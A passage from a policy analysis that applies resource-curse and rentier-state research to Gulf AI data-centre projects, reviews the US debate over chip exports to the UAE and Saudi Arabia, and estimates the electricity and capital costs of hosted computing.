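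Andersen and Ross successfully rebut the claim that there is no resource curse at all. Haber and Menaldo had considered the points they raise, and had also run a model on the years after 1973 and compared oil states with their neighbours. But when Andersen and Ross added the 1980 break to the comparison with neighbours, oil's effect shifted in a negative direction in all four versions they tried, and the shift was statistically significant in three.

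The explanation for the break is less certain. Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that nationalisation caused it, because they lack reliable data on when each government gained control. Nationalisations peaked between 1973 and 1976, several years before the effect becomes clear. A delay is plausible, since institutions change slowly, but other events in those years may also have mattered. In January 1980, for example, President Carter committed the United States to defend the Persian Gulf by force. A ruler with a superpower's protection might have resisted the democratic wave of the 1980s and 1990s regardless of who owned the oil wells.

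Later reviews mostly support a weaker version of the curse. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) pooled the results of 29 statistical studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy worldwide that was too large to dismiss, though it varied a good deal between regions and between countries with different institutions. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) concludes that petroleum tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. That is narrower than saying oil makes countries less democratic, and it fits the Gulf better.

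### A curse that may be confined to Arabia

If oil's political effect varies by region, the average effect is a poor guide to any one place. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become more democratic, while those in the Middle East have stayed firmly autocratic and those in Africa and Southeast Asia have moved in both directions. Mexico and Indonesia, both major producers, became democracies at the end of the last century. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021) concludes that the political curse, if there is one, is found overwhelmingly in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula.

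Smith and Waldner doubt that oil made even those countries autocratic. They argue that the evidence suffers from survivorship bias, because a worldwide dataset contains only places that became sovereign states. Oil and British protection helped several small sheikhdoms on the Gulf coast survive as separate countries, whereas a similar sheikhdom without oil was more likely to be absorbed by a larger neighbour and so be missing from the data. The dataset therefore contains many tiny oil-rich monarchies and hardly any tiny poor ones to compare them with, which makes oil and autocracy look more closely connected than they are. When Smith and Waldner correct for this bias, they no longer find a resource curse.

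Monarchy may be a better explanation than oil for the survival of these regimes. Menaldo (2016), in *Oil curse or monarchical exceptionalism?*, examines the Arab uprisings that began in December 2010. The presidents of Tunisia and Egypt fell, while the king of Morocco, which has almost no oil, introduced reforms and kept his throne. Libya had plenty of oil and no king, and its ruler fell too, though only after Western airstrikes. Bahrain is a harder case for this view, because its royal family put down a mass uprising with the help of Saudi and Emirati forces, so its survival depended partly on the wealth of two other monarchies.

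Scepticism about the resource curse is not very reassuring for a foreign government deciding whether to trust a computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. Citizens of Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar have equally little say over a data centre whether oil, monarchy or foreign protection keeps their governments closed. But the cause affects what happens next. If it is oil income, falling revenue and rising taxes should gradually open these governments. If it is something else, a Gulf state could stop depending on oil altogether and remain just as hard for outsiders to scrutinise.

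### Kuwait and the UAE took different paths

Michael Herb, a political scientist who works on the Gulf, objects to the search for a single effect of oil. In *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse* (2017), he argues that oil money works through many channels, often in opposite directions, and that local politics affects which channels operate. No regression can separate their effects, because there are fewer than 200 countries and only three or four are as rich in oil per citizen as Kuwait.

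One study he cites, by Yu-Ming Liou and Paul Musgrave, illustrates the difficulty. They examined seven countries that came to depend on resource income because of the 1973 rise in oil prices. For each, they combined data from other countries to estimate how it would have developed without the windfall. Algeria developed as the resource curse theory predicts, but Ecuador and Nigeria fit the prediction less closely.

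Herb also criticises the usual measure of oil dependence. Ross's 2001 study divided fuel exports by the size of the economy, so a country could score high because it had a lot of oil or because it was poor and had little else. Qatar, Kuwait and the UAE have by far the highest resource income per citizen, with Saudi Arabia in the next group. Herb thinks that a country with $30,000 of resource income per head works differently from one with $300, and that the difference is more than the same effect multiplied by a hundred.

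Herb argues that the main effect of oil wealth in the richest Gulf states is on jobs. The government can afford to hire most citizens who finish school or university, at salaries that private firms won't match. Private firms hire cheaper workers from abroad instead. Those workers rarely become citizens, because each new citizen would have a claim on the oil money. As a result, 88 per cent of the UAE's population are foreigners, by Herb's figure.

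Kuwait has much the same wealth as the UAE and the same division between citizens and foreigners, but it ended up with more political participation and a less diverse economy. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), Herb attributes this to Kuwait's elected National Assembly, which had real influence. Most Kuwaiti voters lived on state salaries. Because new private businesses paid little tax and mostly employed foreigners, these voters saw little reason to make sacrifices for them, and their representatives acted on that view. Emirati citizens had no comparable voice, so the ruling families and large investors could admit as much cheap labour as they wanted and pursue policies that raised the value of their property.

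This counts against the strong version of rentier theory, because Kuwaiti citizens who paid almost no tax still made demands on their government for decades. They could do so because they had an assembly, but the assembly depended on the emir's consent. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

Kuwait and the UAE, the two countries Herb compares, would probably treat data centres differently, though he was not writing about AI. Data centres employ few people once built and use a lot of electricity, which Gulf governments subsidise, so an assembly like Kuwait's would have had good reason to ask what citizens were getting in return. The lack of an elected body able to delay such projects may help explain why the gigawatt plans are in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, but two countries can differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove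 it.

### Do the host states still live on rent?

Theorists in the 1980s described states that mostly collected oil money and handed it out. Matthew Gray, in *A Theory of "Late Rentierism" in the Arab States of the Gulf* (2011), argued that this picture was out of date. Gulf governments had begun to plan for the long term, set up state companies meant to make a profit, and open parts of their economies to foreign investors. They also responded more to what their people wanted, without becoming democratic, and still relied on oil and gas to fund all this.

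Humain and MGX closely fit Gray's description. But responsiveness in his sense doesn't require disclosure. A ruler who learns that people are angry about power cuts can order a new power station without telling anyone how much of the old one's output went to a data centre.

The public finances have changed too, though unevenly. The figures below all date from before Iran's strikes on the Gulf in 2026.

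- **Saudi Arabia.** Oil brought in about 757 billion of the state's 1,259 billion riyals of revenue in 2024, or 60 per cent. Oil and gas production accounts for roughly a quarter of output.
- **Qatar.** The 2025 budget expected 154 billion of 197 billion Qatari riyals from oil and gas, or 78 per cent. They make up more than a third of output.
- **The UAE.** About three-quarters of output in 2024 came from outside oil and gas. A single figure for revenue would mislead, because each emirate owns its own oil and keeps its own accounts. Abu Dhabi has nearly all of the oil, and the AI campus.

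Taxes have grown as well. Saudi Arabia and the UAE introduced a value-added tax (VAT), a tax on most purchases, at 5 per cent in January 2018, and Saudi Arabia raised its rate to 15 per cent in July 2020. The UAE began taxing company profits at 9 per cent in 2023, and from 2025 it and Qatar set a minimum rate of 15 per cent for large multinationals. Qatar had still not introduced VAT by then, and none of the three countries taxed wages.

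Qatar plainly remains a rentier state by Beblawi's definition. Saudi Arabia still gets most of its revenue from oil, though well below the 90 per cent or more that Beblawi found across the Arab oil states in the 1980s, and it is no longer true that its people pay virtually no tax. The UAE as a whole no longer fits the definition well, but Abu Dhabi does, and its government is the one that matters for Stargate UAE.

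Oil's falling share of the economy can also be misleading. If hotels and property grow faster than oil production, that share drops even if the government has as much oil money per citizen as before. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds also provide income that doesn't depend on taxpayers. A government living on returns from foreign investments would be a rentier in the word's older sense, like the European lending states.

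It also matters who pays the new taxes. Most UAE residents are foreigners, so much of the VAT comes from people who will never vote there and can leave. The traditional exchange of taxes for a political say has little force when the taxpayers are not citizens.

Saudi Arabia is a better test, because citizens make up more than half of its population and its 15 per cent VAT is not far below European rates. If the tax argument, which Ross's data partly supported, is right, the 2020 VAT increase should fairly soon have led people to demand a say in how the government spends the money. Six years later, the kingdom still has no elected national legislature. This seems to support Waterbury's doubts about the argument, but it isn't decisive, because fear may have kept people quiet and the increase came during the pandemic, when people were staying at home.

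### Well-run state companies

The most encouraging evidence for anyone placing chips in the Gulf comes from its state-owned companies. In *Defying the Resource Curse* (2010), Steffen Hertog asked why several Gulf monarchies had created profitable, well-managed state-owned firms, when economists generally expect such firms to be wasteful, especially in oil states.

Hertog argues that these monarchies had no history of populist mobilisation, in which a government rallies the masses by promising jobs and cheap goods, so their state firms did not have to hire workers they didn't need or sell at a loss. He argues that the rulers were also free to set economic policy as they chose, so they could protect a few chosen companies from the officials, relatives and business partners who lived off the rest of the state.

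SABIC, the Saudi petrochemicals company, is Hertog's best-known example. The Saudi government founded it in 1976 to make chemicals from gas that had been burned off as waste at the oil fields. It formed joint ventures with companies such as Exxon and Shell and hired its own engineers and managers outside the ordinary civil service, and the country's top leaders backed it. It became one of the largest chemical producers in the world. Petromin, an older Saudi state company funded by the same oil money, became known for poor management. Hertog writes, in a passage that Herb quotes, that politics decides "which institutions are built with oil money".

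Hertog does not claim to predict how a particular state company will turn out. Humain is less than two years old, so it is too early to tell whether it will become another SABIC or another Petromin. Its position is somewhat like SABIC's, since it has foreign partners and the crown prince's personal support, but a vanity project would also have royal support.

SABIC's record supports the claim that a Gulf state company can run complex facilities well and keep its promises to partners, but it does not show that anyone outside the ruling circle can find out what such a company does and correct it. Both of Hertog's conditions describe rulers who were free of popular pressure. A parliament that could summon SABIC's managers might have protected the public interest, or it might have pressed them to hire voters' relatives. Either way, the managers would have had less of the independence that Hertog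 thinks made the company work.

Research on bribery in the oil industry suggests that that independence can encourage corruption. Some governments let the state oil company award contracts, while others leave the decision to a ministry. *Institutions and the “Resource Curse”* argues that state companies are further from political control than ministries are, and that this creates an opaque environment in which officials have more to gain from misconduct. The companies it describes award rights to produce oil, but a state firm that chooses which customers may rent a cluster has a similar kind of power.

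Good management and accountability can go together. The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *What Makes an Accountable State-Owned Enterprise?* counts Norway's Statoil, now called Equinor, among the strong, modern state companies that have helped their countries manage resources well. But Statoil developed under an elected parliament and a free press, both of which could question its managers whether or not they welcomed it.

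Hertog's finding is most reassuring about security. A competent operator can limit who enters the server rooms, replace faulty equipment and notice an intruder, and it has its own reasons to do so, because a theft of model weights would scare away customers. The finding is also somewhat reassuring about chip controls. A well-run company can keep accurate records of its chips and check who rents them, so it is less likely to admit a forbidden customer by mistake. But if its owners chose to admit one, the same competence would help them hide it.

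The benefit is narrower still for safety checks on training. Skilled staff could preserve the records of a training run and shut it down cleanly when ordered to. But SABIC's history has no bearing on who would have the right to give such orders, or on whether staff would obey a foreign regulator against the wishes of their own government.

Profitable state companies do not improve public accountability and may slightly weaken it. Petromin's failings were hard to hide because a company that loses money eventually has to ask for more, whereas a profitable one has one less occasion to explain its performance.

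## The policy dispute: host frontier AI in the Gulf, keep it at home, or build an independent hub

The terms on which Washington sells chips to the Gulf partly determine whether an operator there would have to obey an American order to stop a training run. Americans have argued over those terms since late 2023, when the Biden administration cut off sales of advanced chips to the Gulf because of Saudi and Emirati links to China. Supporters of the Gulf projects want to sell the region enough American technology to tie it to the United States for decades. Critics want to keep the largest training sites at home, or at least to sell on strict conditions. Gulf officials and writers want to make the region a hub that sells computing to much of the world. Everyone in this debate assumes something about how Gulf governments behave, but the main arguments don't use the research on rentier states.

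### Binding the Gulf to American technology

President Trump's administration took the supporters' side in May 2025. It withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have limited chip sales to most countries, just before Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE and announced the deals. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, explained the thinking a week later in an interview covered in Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*. He said that rejecting the Gulf states would drive them to China and create a "Huawei Belt and Road". Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, and the Belt and Road is China's programme for building infrastructure abroad. Sacks wanted the Gulf to be "the piggy bank" for American AI, and he said the deals obliged Gulf partners to invest at least as much in the United States as they did at home. War on the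 Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) compares the data halls to the military bases of earlier rivalries, because each deal ties a partner to one side's technology and shuts out the other's.

Sacks became more dismissive of the risk that chips would reach China. In May 2025 he called it a concern "we have to take seriously" and pointed to the security requirements in the deals. By July he was sure that Gulf partners would honour them, and The National (2025) quotes him asking, with Iran in mind, "Do we have to alienate everybody?" In March 2026 he called the fears "bogus". *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026) reports his argument that Iran would not be bombing Emirati data centres if they were serving China. But the Emirati sites that Iran had hit belonged to Amazon, so the attacks suggest only that Iran regarded those sites as American. They are not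 evidence about who might rent chips from G42, since a Chinese company renting them secretly would be unlikely to tell Tehran.

The Commerce Department gave more formal reasons in July 2026, when its Bureau of Industry and Security let the Emirati government and a list of approved companies buy advanced chips without a licence. The notice, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its help in the war with Iran, its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States, and its own controls on sensitive exports. The first three reasons explain why Washington might want to reward a friendly government, but only the export controls bear directly on where the chips will end up.

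The effort now extends beyond bilateral deals. In November 2026 the UAE, Qatar and Israel signed the San Francisco Declaration, an American-led accord on protecting AI supply chains. According to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026), it sets out a "common understanding" of which technologies are sensitive and proposes five working groups, so for now it commits the signatories to little.

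Soliman makes the most detailed case outside government for hosting frontier AI in the Gulf. His December 2025 report for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, starts from electricity. He argues that developers short of training data can pay experts to produce more, but they cannot run a data centre without power. China added over 210 GW of solar capacity in the first half of 2025, more than the roughly 182 GW that the entire American solar fleet was due to reach by the end of 2026. The Gulf has energy and money but lacks chips and engineers, which the United States can supply. Soliman thinks the six Gulf monarchies could install 5 to 10 per cent of the world's new AI chips over the next decade. He also thinks Washington has to act soon, because China cannot yet make and export enough advanced chips to fill a gigawatt site but might be able to in a few years.

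Some critics would rather build in Canada, Norway, Finland or Australia. Soliman replies that those alliances are strong enough to survive without exclusive rights to American AI projects, whereas American influence in the Gulf will shrink if the United States stays away. He concedes that chips are scarce and that sending them to the Gulf may leave fewer for Europe, so he also wants more chip factories. He also opposes US reliance on foreign sites alone, which he calls an "unacceptable strategic risk". He would speed up approvals for Gulf investors, with conditions on who uses the equipment, who works on site and where the machines are located. In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, Soliman (2026) maintains his position despite the Iran war and rejects the claim that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory.

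Public opposition makes the American power shortage worse. Marks collects the evidence in *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), a paper for the Arab Gulf States Institute. In a recent Gallup poll, 70 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition had risen from 49 to 61 per cent in four months. The International Energy Agency estimates that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned data-centre projects. The absence of local opposition is therefore part of the Gulf's appeal to American companies, along with its gas and land.

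Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official, supports the deals with more reservations. He divides Washington's debate over chips between "diffusers", who want the world to run on American technology, and "chip hawks", who would sell only to close allies and American companies abroad. In *Compute Is the New Oil*, he expects three benefits from the deals, but only "if done right": they would channel Gulf wealth into American AI companies, let those companies expand where power and permits are easier to get, and displace China as the region's main technology partner.

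*America and the Gulf Must Work Together on Artificial Intelligence*, a version of the essay posted under Eric Vandenbroeck's name, explains what that would take. Chip buyers would have to keep the technology away from Huawei's equipment and staff. Gulf cloud companies would have to watch for customers who hide behind front companies, and report them as promptly as American ones do. AI chips need replacing every few years, so Washington could withhold the next shipment if a Gulf state broke the terms. The essay also argues that Washington should publish the details of the deals, because Americans may turn against agreements that officials made in private while their relatives did business in the Gulf. It doesn't suggest that Saudi or Emirati citizens should see the terms too.

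Supporters generally treat concentrated power in the Gulf as an advantage. Soliman praises sovereign wealth funds that can commit money "without navigating complex parliamentary budget processes", and Mulani and Fort, in a paper on the UAE and Saudi Arabia, list "centralized governance" alongside capital and energy. Luciani thought the same freedom made such rulers hard to hold to account, a drawback that supporters leave out when they count the speed it brings. They also assume that a ruler who profits from the American connection will keep his side of the bargain, but SABIC's record supports that only for commercial promises.

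Benaim accepts that Gulf governments might use AI for repression or to meddle abroad, but argues that they don't need to own the best chips to do so. That is a fair point about surveillance, which works well enough on older or rented machines, but it is less helpful in deciding who would answer for a dangerous model trained in the Gulf. The essay ends with the hope that AI will help these countries develop "from petrostates to global players". But moving away from oil would not open their politics if monarchy or foreign protection, rather than oil, keeps them closed.

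### Keeping the largest sites at home, or selling on strict terms

Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published the main case against large exports, *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, just before Trump's tour that year. The political scientist Andrew Leber joined them in 2026. The 2025 paper opens with Russia's sale of Alaska in 1867 for $7.2 million, decades before anyone struck oil there. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy fear that the United States will likewise part with something before it knows what it is worth. Their main concern is dependence. Successive presidents had to cater to the Middle East's rulers because Americans needed the region's oil, and data centres there could create a similar obligation.

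Opponents of hosting frontier AI in the Gulf dispute that the United States is short of places to build. They argue that much of the difficulty comes from permitting rules, which American governments can change, and that companies that still can't find power can build in allied countries such as Canada or Norway. They think the real shortage is chips, because every major developer is trying to buy as many as it can. They also argue that selling chips only to American companies that build in the Gulf wouldn't fully solve the problem, because once one developer had cheap Gulf power and money, its rivals would feel pressure to follow.

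The Gulf option could prolong the shortage that supporters use to justify it. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, a 2025 analysis, points out that companies able to build in Abu Dhabi will spend less effort pressing for new power lines and faster permits at home. It suggests that Washington could require cloud companies to keep a large share of their chips in the United States, or release chips to the Gulf only as fast as construction advances at home.

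Critics answer the Huawei argument with production figures. Public reports in 2025 suggested that Huawei's manufacturer would make about 400,000 of its AI chips that year, too few for China's own needs. The UAE alone was reportedly to receive up to 500,000 more powerful Nvidia chips a year. Malaysia's plan to deploy the first Huawei AI chips outside China involved only 3,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds that any chip Beijing sent to the Gulf would leave China with one fewer. The figures are more than a year old, so they don't establish what Huawei could sell today.

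Soliman agrees with the critics that China could not supply the Gulf at scale in 2025, but he wants the United States to fill the region's data centres before a competitor can. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that the lack of a competitor lets Washington take its time and ask for more. The choice between these positions depends on how long the American lead will last, and on whether a country that has built everything around Nvidia's chips and software could easily switch.

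The "hard bargain" that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy propose would still allow some hosting. American companies could build data centres with partners such as G42, but not their largest and most advanced ones. Emirati companies could buy enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In return, the Gulf states would stop investing in Chinese AI and chip companies, write export-control laws, keep American and Chinese equipment apart, and let American companies and officials verify how the technology was used.

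A limit of one generation is hard to turn into a number of chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on course for frontier-scale data centres. More than a million by 2027, if they all went to one company, could be enough for the world's largest training cluster. The second threshold is already out of date, because Epoch AI's figures imply that the largest single site now has about 1.5 million. Any fixed cap would soon become much stricter than intended, so officials would have to keep raising it, and buyers would lobby them each time.

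The critics' other main worry is that safeguards will be weak in practice. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that China is the UAE's largest non-oil trading partner and the two countries' air forces have exercised together in Xinjiang. They also find it revealing that Beijing did not protest when G42 cut its ties with Huawei in 2023. That silence is weak evidence, since China may not have wanted to offend a major trading partner.

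Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes how G42 gave up its holdings in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which helped clear the way for Microsoft's investment. This was what G42's American partners wanted, but control of the holdings passed to a new investment vehicle under Sheikh Tahnoun, who also controls G42. Lawfare accepts the deals and proposes using them to win concessions, such as getting Gulf governments to replace the Chinese cloud services they still use, and to steer Gulf money into American-led projects in poorer countries.

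The July 2026 rule sharpened the dispute. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that Washington gave away control over computing power, perhaps one of its most valuable assets, and got little visible in return. In November 2025, the Commerce Department had reportedly approved chips for G42 and Humain only after pressing the UAE to deliver promised investments, and had attached security and reporting conditions. Without licences, officials lose the document that carried those conditions, including limits on remote use from China. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a mostly American-owned company, but they appear to have made no new security commitments. Just Security also says the Trump family's financial ties to G42's chairman may have helped. It expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment.

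Chris McGuire, who worked on national security in both the Trump and Biden administrations and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, made two objections on the day BIS released the rule. Eastland and King, in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*, quote his warning that the UAE would become "a backdoor for China" and that the sales would worsen an extreme shortage of AI chips in the United States. The backdoor argument depends heavily on how the Gulf is governed, because someone in the UAE would have to give a Chinese customer access to the chips or fail to notice that the customer had it. The shortage argument would apply equally to chips sold to a Norwegian company, so it has nothing to do with Gulf governance.

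Critics assume that the host governments have their own interests and will act on them when the stakes are high. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy describe the Gulf states as autocracies with advanced surveillance and a habit of spying on Americans, and conclude that no amount of technology or investment will make them fully trustworthy. They don't ask why these states are autocratic, and their comparison with oil concerns the buyer, whereas rentier theory is about the seller. As a result, their remedies would inform American officials and companies but not the Gulf public. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, looks more closely at how hosting might affect the host country, and warns that governments could use chips bought for civilian purposes to strengthen authoritarian rule.

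### Building a hub that belongs to the Gulf

Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42, wants the UAE to export AI services. In EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), he links the idea to the Abu Dhabi campus, which he says could reach about four billion people through the country's network connections. This is an estimate of potential reach, with no published method. G42 has given no forecast of export income and named no foreign customers for the campus, and the Emirati government has set no target for replacing energy exports with AI. The country's AI minister has likewise spoken of serving countries that can't develop the technology themselves.

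Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions. According to Soliman, it wants to become a regional hub that provides AI capacity to emerging markets. One executive based in the kingdom called the Gulf a "third epicenter" of AI after the United States and China.

In the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips*, an Emirati writer says he wants the UAE to produce computing power and to be the place where the whole region rents it. His grandfather dived for pearls, his father worked in oil, and he expects the next fortune to come from compute. He argues that each generation should use the resource of its age without becoming attached to it. He calls the computing hub the country's most ambitious bet and "the one most likely to fail".

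One reason it might fail is that the UAE had its own pearls and oil but must buy its chips. A columnist in the Qatari newspaper Gulf Times similarly argues that oil can be stored and shipped, but computing power has to be produced, cooled and defended where it stands, with chips that arrive only if Washington allows it. The columnist still thinks that owning the infrastructure, and the sovereignty that comes with it, could be decisive. Independence here is limited. According to i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026), the UAE wants to build the infrastructure on which the most advanced models and chips run, rather than compete with the United States on the models and chips themselves.

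Gulf governments are also maintaining ties with other suppliers and partners. MGX has put more money into a data centre near Paris with the French AI company Mistral, and Aramco has invested in a French maker of quantum computers. *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European think tank ECFR, presents such investments as a way for Europe to avoid relying on either American or Chinese technology. They could do the same for the Gulf. Soliman favours the American partnership but thinks the Gulf states could still pursue their plans without Washington by working with Beijing, though this would take longer and be more complicated. G42's promise to become American is somewhat at odds with these efforts to diversify. If the company keeps it, most of the profit from Peng Xiao's export business could go to American shareholders.

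Gulf states may want to host AI for protection as well as income. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Semafor, calls AI "the mother of all insurance policies", because Washington might defend countries that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had come to rely on. This resembles the prediction, drawn from Beblawi's work on aid, that oil states will spend money abroad to secure protection. But rich, lightly populated countries near Iran would want a protector however their governments were funded, so this motive alone doesn't support rentier theory.

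Advocates of a Gulf hub assume the government plans decades ahead and can carry out its plans. They use "sovereignty" to mean the country's freedom from foreign control, and they don't discuss who inside the country would control the machines. They don't use rentier theory either, although their story of pearls, oil and compute is about how a country might survive the loss of its main source of rent. The new income they describe would mostly go to the same state-linked companies. Luciani would have asked whether the government needed its people's work or taxes to earn this income.

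### Six disputed questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values. Cheap electricity will not persuade someone who thinks that no autocracy should host frontier AI. But the arguments also depend on factual questions, and the camps disagree about six in particular.

- **Does hosting yield a rent?** Peng Xiao's export plan and the comparison with oil both suggest that computing could earn far more than it costs to provide. If it brings only an ordinary return on expensive American chips, it will give the Gulf states less money and less influence than either admirers or critics expect.
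- **What do the export rules require?** The Commerce Department says that it works closely with Emirati authorities to prevent diversion. Just Security's analysts think the July 2026 rule removed much of Washington's ability to set conditions.
- **Who holds the leverage once a cluster is running?** Benaim's essay expects the need for replacement chips to keep Gulf states in line. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy fear that American companies will come to depend on their hosts, who could freeze payments, turn to China or even seize the chips.
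- **What does sovereign money buy?** Sacks sees a source of cash for American AI. Critics see growing Emirati influence over American policy, while Cook thinks Gulf rulers are hoping for military protection.
- **Who can inspect a cluster or halt a training run?** Supporters rely on security terms that are mostly not public, and critics want American officials to have access. A hub under Gulf control would presumably leave the decision to the host government.
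- **Can the sites be secured?** Sacks and Soliman believe that the risks of diversion and attack are manageable. McGuire expects China to get access to the chips, and Just Security's analysts doubt that the United States can still do enough to protect model weights in the Gulf, or that critical computing belongs within range of Iranian missiles.

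## Whether hosted computing earns a rent like oil

Saudi Arabia's finance minister, Mohammed al-Jadaan, has said that the kingdom will export data instead of oil. Zalayat (2026), in *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil*, argues that Gulf rulers want AI to help pay for the welfare, subsidies and public jobs that energy exports now support. To do that, hosting would have to earn far more than it costs. But the predictions of rentier theory could apply to computing even if hosting earned very little, as long as oil revenue kept paying for it.

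Whether hosting yields a rent is a matter of subtraction:

Rent = fees from tenants − power at its full value − loss of value of chips and buildings − a normal return on the money invested

The full value of power includes what the fuel could have sold for abroad. A normal return is what a sovereign wealth fund could have earned on a similar investment elsewhere. A state company with cheap fuel and free capital can therefore report a profit while the country loses money. The fees in the large Gulf contracts aren't public, so most of what follows concerns costs.

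### Oil and computing compared

| Feature | Oil | Hosted computing |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the scarce input | The state owns the reservoir | Nvidia sells the chips and Washington decides who may buy them; the host supplies land and power |
| How fast the asset loses value | Oil in the ground keeps for decades | Chips may be out of date in three to seven years |
| How many people it employs | Few | Thousands during construction, probably few afterwards |
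| Who receives the revenue | Mostly the state | The host's company gets fees but has to pay for chips; the AI developer collects from users |
| Whether the host can withhold it | Yes, and with great effect when supplies are tight | Yes, but data centres elsewhere can run the same models |

Oil earns a rent because a good reservoir is cheap to pump and nobody can build another. In a data centre, the chips are the scarce part, and Nvidia has close to a monopoly on them. Alexander puts its chip sales at more than $200 billion in 2025, up about 65 per cent in a year. Much of the rent in AI hardware therefore goes to an American company before a Gulf cluster serves any customers. American companies were also due to get most of the chips sent to the UAE. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) reports that, under the May 2025 deal, G42 would keep 20 per cent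 of an annual quota of 500,000 chips.

Chips also lose value whether or not anyone uses them, whereas a government can leave oil in the ground when prices are low. According to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), newer chips will surpass today's best in five to seven years. Epoch AI's cost model of a typical 1 GW American site puts the annual cost at about $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three.

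Computing most resembles oil in how few people it takes to run. More than 5,000 people were working on the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE in December 2025, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025), but construction jobs end when the buildings open. Zalayat reports that Gulf rulers promise well-paid jobs from AI, but most of those jobs, if they come, will have to be in companies that use the computing.

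An embargo would be harder to arrange with computing than with oil because, as CSIS points out, computing depends on chips, software, energy and data centres in many locations, and no single place gives one country control of supply. Even if Humain reached 6.6 GW by 2034, Saudi Arabia would handle only 6 to 7 per cent of the world's AI work, by Phenomenal World's figures. Marks thinks a computing landlord still has a stronger hold on its customers than an oil seller does, since tenants keep their data, model weights and customer connections on the landlord's property. But Marks also describes inference, which is most of what the Gulf has attracted so far, as "migratory" and sensitive to price, and a landlord can't charge much above the going rate to tenants who can easily leave.

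### What cheap electricity is worth

Cheap power is the Gulf's most obvious advantage. A 1 GW cluster running at 90 per cent of capacity uses about 7.9 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so power that is 3 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper saves about $240 million. If the cluster cost $30 billion and its owner writes it off over five years, depreciation is $6 billion a year, or 25 times the saving. This rough estimate leaves out financing and the extra power needed for cooling in a hot climate.

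The $30 billion figure comes from the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, who said in January 2026 that Stargate UAE would cost more than that. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) doesn't specify whether the sum includes chips, and it conflates the 1 GW cluster with the 5 GW campus. The figure almost certainly covers one gigawatt, including chips. Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles AI servers, estimates that a 1 GW site with Nvidia's newest Vera Rubin chips costs up to $47 billion. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, the site would hold up to 3,557 racks of servers at about $9.1 million each. The racks alone come to $32 billion, leaving about $15 billion for everything else. At that rate, five gigawatts would cost more than $70 billion even without servers.

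For annual costs, Epoch AI's American model is more useful than a simple write-off because it includes financing, maintenance and taxes. Its central estimate is $8.5 billion a year for 1 GW. The model assumes that the computers draw 71 per cent of their maximum power on average and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. It also assumes that the site uses 1.14 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, mainly because of cooling. Engineers call this ratio power usage effectiveness (PUE). The annual power bill is therefore:

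1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.71 × 1.14 × $83.40 per MWh ≈ $590 million

This is about 7 per cent of the total annual cost. Gulf sites pay less for each unit of power but need more units. *AI and Energy* (Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Saudi energy think tank KAPSARC, puts the average PUE of Saudi data centres at about 1.5. Alexander gives 1.8 for the region. New AI sites with liquid cooling should have a lower PUE than these averages, so the table shows the Gulf bills at both the American PUE and 1.5.

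| Tariff | Price per kWh | Annual bill at PUE 1.14 | Annual bill at PUE 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, average weighted by data-centre projects | 8.3 cents | $590 million | not applicable |
| Saudi Arabia, cloud computing | 4.8 cents | $340 million | $450 million |
| Abu Dhabi, commercial | 5.4 cents | $390 million | $510 million |
| Abu Dhabi, large industry | 7.8 cents | $550 million | $730 million |

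The Abu Dhabi commercial price comes from *Rates And Tariffs 2025*, the price list of ADDC, a local electricity distributor. ADDC charges large industrial customers 27 fils (7.4 cents) per kilowatt-hour, except between 10 am and 10 pm from June to September, when it charges 36.6 fils (10 cents). The average is 7.8 cents for a site that runs around the clock. These prices may not apply to a large AI cluster. Alshehri and colleagues note that Saudi Arabia had not yet decided what it would charge data centres, and Abu Dhabi is preparing a separate tariff for them.

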